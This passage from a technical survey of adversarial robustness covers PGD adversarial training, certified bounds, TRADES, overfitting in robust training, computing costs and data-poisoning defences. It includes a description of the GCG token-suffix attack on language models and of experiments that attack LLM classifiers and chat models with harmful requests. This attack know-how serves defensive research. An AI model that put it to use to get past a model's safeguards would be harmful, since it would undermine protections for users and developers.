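If different searches reached very different losses, training against any one of them would leave the network vulnerable to others. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed changes, yet their losses were close together, with no extreme values. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much worse changes, and that a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist.

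Attacks that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they make the network misclassify a particular image. Their second test case was MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one starting point. With 100 steps and 20 starting points, accuracy under attack fell to 89.3%.

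The network's size also mattered. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a very small network and kept doubling its size. The small networks could learn to read unaltered digits, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. A robust classifier has to separate whole boxes around the training points, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the points themselves.

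On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide:

| Network and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, trained on FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, trained on PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, trained on FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
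| Wide, trained on PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones because they had learned specifically to handle the very narrow range of changes that FGSM produces. PGD fooled them on every test image.

Training on PGD examples gave the wide network a robust accuracy of 45.8%, which Mądry and colleagues called significant but "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy was higher, at 64.2%, when the attacker had no access to the network and used images that fooled a separately trained copy.

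The much better result on MNIST is partly due to the images, which are nearly black and white. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the robust network, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these set every pixel below some threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who can add at most 0.3 to a blank pixel can't change the filter's output. This shortcut isn't available for photographs, and even on digits it wasn't enough by itself. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. The robust network's accuracy on digits also dropped sharply once ε went slightly above 0.3, the budget used in training.

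### Bounds from above

An attack search gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so it can overestimate robust accuracy. A certified bound is a calculated upper limit on that loss. It may be higher than the loss any change in S can cause, so it can underestimate robust accuracy. If the classifier is still correct at that limit, it is correct for every change in S.

The simplest such calculation is interval bound propagation. It replaces each input value with the interval in which it may lie, then computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. For example, with an input of (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose the network has two ReLUs, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the classification is correct when the score h₁ − h₂ − 0.1 is positive. Then h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and h₂ between 0.1 and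 0.5. The lowest score these intervals allow is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the method can't certify the example.

In fact the classifier is safe here. Both ReLUs have positive inputs throughout the box, so the score is 2x₂ − 0.1, and its true minimum is 0.1. The interval calculation combined the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.6. In a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer.

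Convex relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on each other. It describes a network by linear equations and inequalities, and replaces each ReLU whose input z may have either sign by the smallest convex region containing its graph. If z ranges from l below zero to u above zero, the output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

A linear-programming solver can find the lowest score over all values that meet these conditions. In the small example no ReLU is in doubt, so the solver finds the exact minimum, 0.1. When ReLUs are in doubt, the relaxation allows outputs that the network can't produce. For instance, with l = −1 and u = 1, it allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

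Exact verification removes this slack by considering every ReLU in doubt both on and off. Once each is fixed, the network is linear and the worst case is easy to find, but 100 ReLUs in doubt give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Good solvers rule out most combinations without examining each one, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time on some networks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) note in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that certification methods don't always scale to large image networks.

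A defender can also train a network to make a certified bound small. The bound overstates the harm an attacker can do, so training against it can reduce accuracy severely. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists a 2018 network, trained with a convex relaxation, that correctly classified only 27.07% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 23.54% of images attacked with 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.30% and 47.04% in the same comparison.

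Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee without any analysis of the network's interior. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives that answer with probability p, greater than one half. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the centre of the noise, and a small shift can change the probability of any outcome by only a limited amount. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates the noisy copies that get the answer from those that don't. The probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half, so that the answer doesn't change, as long as

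‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58. The method works for any classifier, but it protects only the smoothed version, which has to run the classifier many times per image. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. More noise increases the radius for a fixed p, but it also makes images harder to recognize, which lowers p.

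The radius is also an ℓ2 length, which doesn't translate well into a limit on each value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing each of them by 8/255 makes a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, three times the radius in the example.

### The loss of clean accuracy

In the 2017 experiments the wide network lost almost eight points on unaltered CIFAR-10 images when it was trained on PGD. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that the defender should control directly. They divide the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

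robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

The two parts can conflict completely. Zhang and colleagues describe a line divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is useless, but its robust error is only 50%, because it is wrong half the time with or without an attacker. The example is extreme because it breaks the rule that no change in S may alter the right answer, but real classes can also come close to each other.

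Their method, TRADES, minimizes

average of { L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) }

where f(x) is the model's output. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes any nearby input x′ on which the model's output differs from its output on x. The correct label y doesn't appear in the second term, so the defender can also compute it on images that nobody has labelled. The search has to start from a slightly altered image, because at x itself the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

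The setting 1/λ determines how much clean accuracy the defender gives up. With a fairly small network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Between the last two settings, the network lost about five points of clean accuracy and gained six of robust accuracy. The trade-off was much better on MNIST with ε = 0.1, where going from the smallest to the largest setting lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by more than four points.

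With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly ten points more than the 47.04% that the method of Mądry and colleagues scored in the same test. Zhang and colleagues also won a 2018 competition for robust classifiers that drew about 2,000 submissions. The new loss function seemed to be a large advance.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that most of that advance came from something else. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust error on test images throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter steps), then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and it contrasts with ordinary deep learning, where training for longer rarely does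 harm.

When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at the best point, it had a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The TRADES result also came from a model saved before the end of training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

The effect appeared on every dataset tested. With a limit on each colour value, robust error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on photographs of house numbers, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit, it rose by only 2.7 percentage points.

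Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Rice and colleagues chose when to stop by looking at test results, which slightly inflates their figures. A developer should use a separate set of images to make that choice. They also tried penalties on large weights, smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, covering parts of the training images, and blending pairs of them. None of these did better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

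More training images address the same shortage. Zhao and colleagues describe how researchers first collected extra photographs, then generated images with diffusion models, the kind of program behind many image generators. The researchers found that better generators led to more robust classifiers.

The cause of the overfitting is less clear. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that, if the classes are well separated and the budget is suitable, infinitely many large networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked data. So a near-perfect fit isn't harmful in itself. But the proof constructs these networks directly and doesn't show that the training loop would find them.

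### Different aims for attacker and defender

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the loss function. In the formula of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes, which makes it a zero-sum game. Both care about the number of wrong answers, but that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Training programs therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

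As with the logistic loss, a defender who makes the cross-entropy loss small also makes errors rare, but an attacker who makes it large may not cause any error. Suppose an attacker can change the input to a ten-class model in two ways. The first change leaves the model almost completely unsure, with a probability of 0.11 for the correct label, 0.09 for one other, and 0.10 for each of the rest. The model is still right, and its loss is 2.21. The second change gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The model is now wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses the first change and concludes that the attack failed, although the second would have succeeded.

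Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong label, the attacker searches for the change that most increases that label's score relative to the correct one, then keeps the change that gives the largest lead. If this lead is positive, the model misclassifies the changed image. If even the true maximum is negative, no successful attack exists in S. The defender still lowers the cross-entropy loss, now on the image this attack produces. With ten classes, training requires nine searches per image instead of one, which adds considerably to the computation.

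In tests on CIFAR-10 with a small network, the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 45.91% at its best point to 39.45% at the end of training. With the new method, it fell only from 45.22% to 45.00%. The new method largely removed robust overfitting, but it didn't reach a higher peak at the same number of attack steps. The drop for ordinary PGD training was also smaller, at less than two percentage points, under another attack that adjusts its own step size.

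Robey and colleagues argue that the usual formula gives no guarantee of robustness. That seems too strong, because if the true worst-case cross-entropy is low, wrong answers must be rare, whatever the attacker's objective. Their criticism applies when the loss stays high on many images, as it does on CIFAR-10, because an attack can then raise the loss by making the model unsure instead of wrong. With only two classes the problem disappears, since lowering the probability of the correct label always raises that of the only wrong one.

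### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records how well image classifiers withstand AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with that of ordinarily trained ones. The gap below is the average difference in clean accuracy between an adversarially trained model and an ordinarily trained one of the same or similar design. The leader is the model with the highest robust accuracy.

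| Dataset and limit | Models | Average gap in clean accuracy | Leader, clean | Leader, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length of 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 17.5 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leading CIFAR-10 result is a large improvement on the 45.8% achieved in 2017. But barely noticeable changes to the test images still make the model misclassify about 18% of them, in addition to the 6.4% it gets wrong without an attack.

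The comparison of clean accuracy is rough. For 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used the accuracy of a related network instead. The 17.5-point gap on CIFAR-100 is probably too large. Bunzel puts the leading CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its related network, which implies an accuracy of 95.34% for that network. Bunzel gives exactly the same accuracy for the network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, so the figure may come from the wrong dataset. The average gap is 14.0 points among the ten CIFAR-100 models that were compared with an ordinary network of the same design.

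All four leaders use a technique that *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced. It inserts an operation before every activation function, such as a ReLU, in a network that has already had adversarial training. When a value is close to its average over the training data, the operation replaces it with that average, which removes some of the variation an attacker could use. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives a different ranking for CIFAR-10, with a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. That network has the same basic design as the MeanSparse leader.

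Progress on this leaderboard seems to have slowed. Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues still treated robust ImageNet models of that generation as the state of the art in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The best of the four models they chose classified 79.7% of 1,000 sampled images correctly when the images were unaltered and 62.3% under AutoAttack, close to the leader in Bunzel's comparison.

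Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models sort images as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust models confidently disagreed, for instance about whether a picture showed a lion or a race car, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each model matched a person's choice about half the time on the pictures made to set it against another model. This is partly a result of the test's design, because when two models choose different labels, only one can match the person's choice. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small changes in ordinary photographs had not made these models classify stranger pictures as people do.

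## Counting and cutting the computing cost

Searching for the worst change before every update makes adversarial training slow. To compute a gradient, the training program runs a forward pass through the network, which gives the output and the loss, and then a backward pass, which works out how each layer contributed to the loss. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per update. An attack of K steps adds K of each, so

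cost of an adversarial update ≈ (K + 1) × cost of an ordinary update

With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, training costs about eight times as much as usual.

This slightly overstates the extra computation, because an attack step doesn't need the gradient for the parameters. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure computation in forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes in ordinary training, but only about as much as one if the program needs just the gradient for the image. An ordinary update therefore takes 3 units and an attack step 2, so training with K attack steps takes (2K + 3)/3 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 5.7 times as much for seven steps. Their own training loop takes 27 units per update, nine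 times the ordinary amount: 20 for a ten-step attack, 1 for the output on the unaltered image, and 6 for an update with the TRADES loss, which needs the network's output on both versions of the image.

Measured times fall between the two estimates. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with two graphics processors (GPUs). Ordinary training took 1.2 hours and seven-step training took 9.1 hours, 7.4 times as long. On a larger set of ImageNet photographs, the times were 17.7 and 127.5 hours. Using eight GPUs cut the seven-step CIFAR-10 run to 3.0 hours but raised the total computing time from about 18 GPU-hours to 24.

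The extra factor applies to the whole training run, so it also multiplies the cost of a larger network or more data. For their image networks, Bartoldson and colleagues give the total as

arithmetic operations ≈ 7,822 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images processed, counting repeats. Doubling both makes the run four times as expensive.

### Cheaper attacks during training

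The gradients for the image and the parameters share much of their calculation. In 2019, Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which computes both in one backward pass. The program uses the image gradient to make the image more damaging and the parameter gradient to improve the network. A single pass gives only a one-step attack, so the program repeats each batch m times in a row, typically eight on CIFAR-10, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. The total computation is then close to that of ordinary training.

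Free training starts its attack on each new batch from the changes it found for the previous one. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a newer fast method, links this choice to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) doubted that one batch's changes would suit the next. They suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack didn't start at the original image.

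Wong and colleagues therefore returned to the one-step attack, FGSM, and gave it a random start, as in PGD. On CIFAR-10, the attack also keeps each colour value within the allowed range, as PGD does, but it makes one move of 10 instead of seven moves of 2. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of eight. They also used two general shortcuts, 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls once, which reduces the number of passes through the data.

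| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, original settings | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| PGD, 7 steps, with shortcuts | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8, original settings | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 8, with shortcuts | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| One step, random start, with shortcuts | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step, no random start, with shortcuts | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |

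The networks trained with shortcuts were tested against a 50-step PGD attack from ten starting points. The two older results were measured on different networks with weaker attacks.

Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their table doesn't quite support this, because PGD training with the same shortcuts scored 4.6 points higher. Most of the reduction from 83 hours to 12 minutes also came from the shortcuts rather than the one-step attack. With the shortcuts, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and one-step training in 6.3.

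Wong and colleagues used exact verification to show that one-step training can produce real robustness, not just good results on a weak test. For small digit classifiers with ε = 0.1, 96.8% of digits were safe from every allowed change after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, one-step training took 12.1 hours and reached 43.4% robust accuracy, while free training took 52.2 hours and reached 43.3%. Goodwin and colleagues found that one-step training with an ℓ2 limit did better than seven-step training against small changes but worse against large ones.

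Another way to save compute is to train a model normally and use attacks only in a short final stage of fine-tuning. If that stage is a fraction f as long as the original training, the total compute is 1 + (K + 1)f times that of ordinary training. With seven steps and f = 5%, that is 1.4 times instead of 8. There is some evidence from language models that little fine-tuning may be needed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned spam classifiers on attacked messages, using 0.001% as much compute as the models' original training. This cut an attack's success rate from half to less than 10%.

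### Catastrophic overfitting

The one-step network trained without a random start ended at 0.00% because of a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, often within one pass through the data, but still resists the one-step attack used in training. Unlike in robust overfitting, PGD defeats the network even on its training images.

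*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Early in training, the loss was nearly linear within the budget, as FGSM requires, and the two attacks did almost equal damage. At the collapse, the loss became strongly curved, so the gradient at the original image no longer pointed towards a damaging change.

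Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every few dozen batches to examine this more closely. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack had stopped working, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images.

Pan also examined why training doesn't undo the damage. A running average of the parameters, kept during training, stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan measured the training loss along a straight line from these averaged parameters to the collapsed ones. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77%, so minimizing the loss does little to reverse the collapse.

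Developers can detect the collapse by periodically running a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each pass through the data, and stopped training when accuracy dropped. This preserved a robust accuracy of 38.86% for the network trained without a random start. The attack used for the check must be strong enough, because in Pan's runs accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse. An earlier warning came from the direction of the training attack, which drifted away from that of a PGD attack over the 200–300 batches before robustness fell.

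A random start helps to a limited extent. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it exposes the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that it helps by making the changes smaller, since the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. They calculated that a random start reduces the change from 8/255 to about 7/255 per colour value. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. When they forced every PGD change to the full ±8/255, which removed most of the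 variety, PGD training did as well as before. This is good evidence for their explanation, at least at this perturbation budget.

Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction, which keeps the loss close to linear. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) takes a simpler approach, switching to PGD attacks for a few batches when the collapse happens and then returning to FGSM. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust.

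Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty methods using the same 18-layer network, the same number of passes and no extra images. For each run they kept the version with the best accuracy under PGD on a separate set of images. The CIFAR-10 results include:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 32 |
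| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged parameters | 50.5% | 117 |

NuAT is a one-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan and Yao say that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the best of them surpass it only when the PGD network lacks parameter averaging, which the benchmark otherwise applies to every method. NuAT comes within half a point of the averaged PGD network in less than half the time. GradAlign loses most of the time saved by using one step.

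Some fast methods remain unreliable. ELLE, for example, averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

To counter collapse, Pan resets the model to its averaged parameters whenever accuracy under PGD falls too far below its previous best. Without the resets, the one-step method, which resembles NuAT, collapsed in half its CIFAR-10 runs. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, level with PGD training with averaged parameters in the benchmark. The resets don't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged parameters eventually drift too.

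### What more computing buys for images

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 estimated how much robustness a developer could gain by using more computing power. Their estimates reflect the state of CIFAR-10 research at that time.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models, varying the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million generated images. They took the best model at each level of compute and fitted a curve:

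accuracy under AutoAttack = 50.86 × (compute)^0.01

With an exponent this small, doubling the compute would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 60.4%, and increasing it a hundredfold would raise it to 62.8%. Electricity costs grew almost in proportion to compute.

The exact curve is somewhat uncertain, because Debenedetti and colleagues trained each setting only once and couldn't reproduce an earlier result of 63.58%. They reached only 59.92% with what they believed was the same recipe. By their formula, closing that gap would take nearly 400 times the compute, so unidentified details of the recipe evidently mattered more than any feasible increase in compute. They also found that accuracy rose faster with compute when the training data included generated images.

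Bartoldson and colleagues explored this further with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss under attack to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N and D again stand for parameters and images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E remains however much a developer spends. Better image generators reduce both B and E. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the best division between network and data. With good generated images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold budget calls for roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the images.

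By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.59%. With a larger budget and 500 million training images, they reached 73.71%, then a record.

Their formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. They estimated that coming close to it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 then-current GPUs. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude.

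To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. With GPT-4 as a fourth participant, they judged that 727 no longer showed the labelled object clearly, including some that clearly showed something else. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The sample was very small and the three people worked on the project, but the result suggests that a budget of 8/255 sometimes breaks the rule that no allowed change may alter the right answer.

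Since then, the leading RobustBench result has risen by only 1.6 points, with MeanSparse now at the top. Pan and Yao warn that results from networks trained on hundreds of millions of generated images may be too optimistic, because such large sets can blur the line between training and test data, so their benchmark bans generated images.

### Why text costs more

An attacker can change a colour value from 107 to 109, but can't move a word slightly along a gradient, because a small step away from a token's vector usually leads to a point that matches no token.

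The gradient can still help the attack program choose which token to try. Suppose the current token has the vector (1, 0) and the gradient of the loss there is (0.5, 1). Replacing it with a token at (0, 2) changes the vector by (−1, 2), so the estimated rise in loss is −1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5. This estimate may be badly wrong, because the gradient describes how the loss changes only very close to (1, 0), so the program has to run the model on the new text to compute the actual loss.

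A widely used attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds a string of tokens to a prompt. It then repeatedly uses the gradient to list promising single-token replacements, tests some of them and keeps the best. With ten added tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, each round has about 320,000 possible replacements. If the program tests 100 of them per round for 50 rounds, it needs 5,000 forward passes to attack one prompt, while a seven-step image attack needs seven. Training on embedding-space perturbations avoids this search because the program can follow the gradient without finding real tokens.

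### Attack and defence budgets for language models

Howe and colleagues studied which side benefits when attackers and defenders both get more compute. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers for six tasks: spotting spam, telling whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the less harmful of two replies, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. They used the Qwen2.5 models for only the first four. They also sent harmful requests to chat versions of Qwen2.5 and used GPT-4o to judge whether the models had answered.

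The attacks added tokens to the text. One added ten random tokens and tried again if that failed, GCG optimized ten tokens for each example, and BEAST built up a string of 25 tokens without using gradients. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that the model had handled correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes wouldn't look like successful attacks.

Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

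Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more total compute, because each round used more.

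The study compared defence and attack by counting the arithmetic operations used for adversarial training and those an attacker needs per example. When comparing attacks on models of different sizes, it divided the attacker's operations by those used to pretrain the model, because any attack takes more operations on a larger model simply because running the model does. Some of the Pythia results include a manual correction for a bug in the code that counted operations.

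For each model size, they then plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute used for defence, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that if the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its own to keep the same success rate. Every slope was below 1, so attackers had the advantage in this sense at every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much compute forces the attacker to use only twice as much. The slopes were lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

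The slope describes how the two computing costs grow, not which is larger. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments needs new computation for each example. An attack can therefore become too expensive for most people even while the slope favours attackers.

Howe and colleagues think the attacker's advantage might eventually reverse, because larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defence compute. If that trend continues, a sufficiently large model could take more compute to attack than to defend. However, the slope of attack compute against defence compute stayed below 1 for each model, so the defender would have to keep moving to larger models as well as training them more. The forecast also extrapolates from models with at most about 12 billion parameters, tested mainly on classification tasks.

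Larger models adapted better to one unfamiliar attack. After training against attack strings placed at the end of the text, they kept most of their resistance when the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning, although Howe and colleagues ran that compute-intensive test only once per model.

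The defence in these experiments also required a lot of computation, because every training attack needed a GCG search. Howe and colleagues note that searching among the model's internal vectors takes less computation and might change the slopes in the defender's favour.

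## Defending a model against poisoned training data

A spammer who marks advertisements "not spam" acts before the mail provider retrains its filter. This reverses the order in adversarial training, where the developer sets the parameters before the attacker looks for a damaging input. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) describes poisoning as a game with three steps. First, n clean training examples are generated. The attacker then studies them and adds εn examples of any kind. Finally, the defender trains a model on all of them without knowing which ones the attacker added. The score is the model's loss on new, clean data.

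Here ε is a share of the data, not the size of a change to an input. The statistician Peter Huber's contamination model expresses the same idea with distributions:

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the honest source and Q is any distribution the attacker chooses. With ε = 0.03, about three in every hundred training examples come from Q. Much recent theory assumes a stronger attacker, who sees the honest examples and replaces a share ε of them. This attacker can therefore remove helpful examples as well as add harmful ones.

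Because the defender moves second, there is a chance to find the damage and repair it. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace two schools of method to this difference in timing. DRO prepares for changes that come after training, so it assumes the worst distribution in its set. Robust statistics deals with errors that are already in the data. It considers a set R of distributions P′ that the data might have had before the damage, and picks the one that the model fits best, so DRO's inner maximum becomes a minimum:

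min over θ of min over P′ in R of E_P′[ L ]

Blanchet and colleagues call DRO pessimistic and robust statistics optimistic. The optimism can be misplaced, since an attacker who knows how the defender cleans the data can plan around it. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the cleaning method, because a defence should not rely on secrecy.

### One high loss, two opposite treatments

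The two approaches weight the four training examples with losses 1, 1, 1 and 5 very differently. At a temperature of 2, the KL version of DRO gave the last example a weight of 0.71. Trimming, a simple method from robust statistics, drops the quarter of the data with the highest loss, so the last example gets a weight of zero and the average loss falls from 2 to 1.

The losses alone are not enough to determine whether trimming or DRO is right. If the last example is an advertisement that a spammer marked "not spam", trimming removes it, while DRO trains the filter mostly to fit the false label. But if it is a correctly labelled message in a language that few customers use, trimming removes the only example from which the filter could learn to handle those customers' messages.

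Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found this problem on real data. They trained small networks on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. Two forms of DRO did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data. Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 examples with high losses, in five rounds of 200, and both forms became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned set brought the problem back but hardly affected ordinary training.

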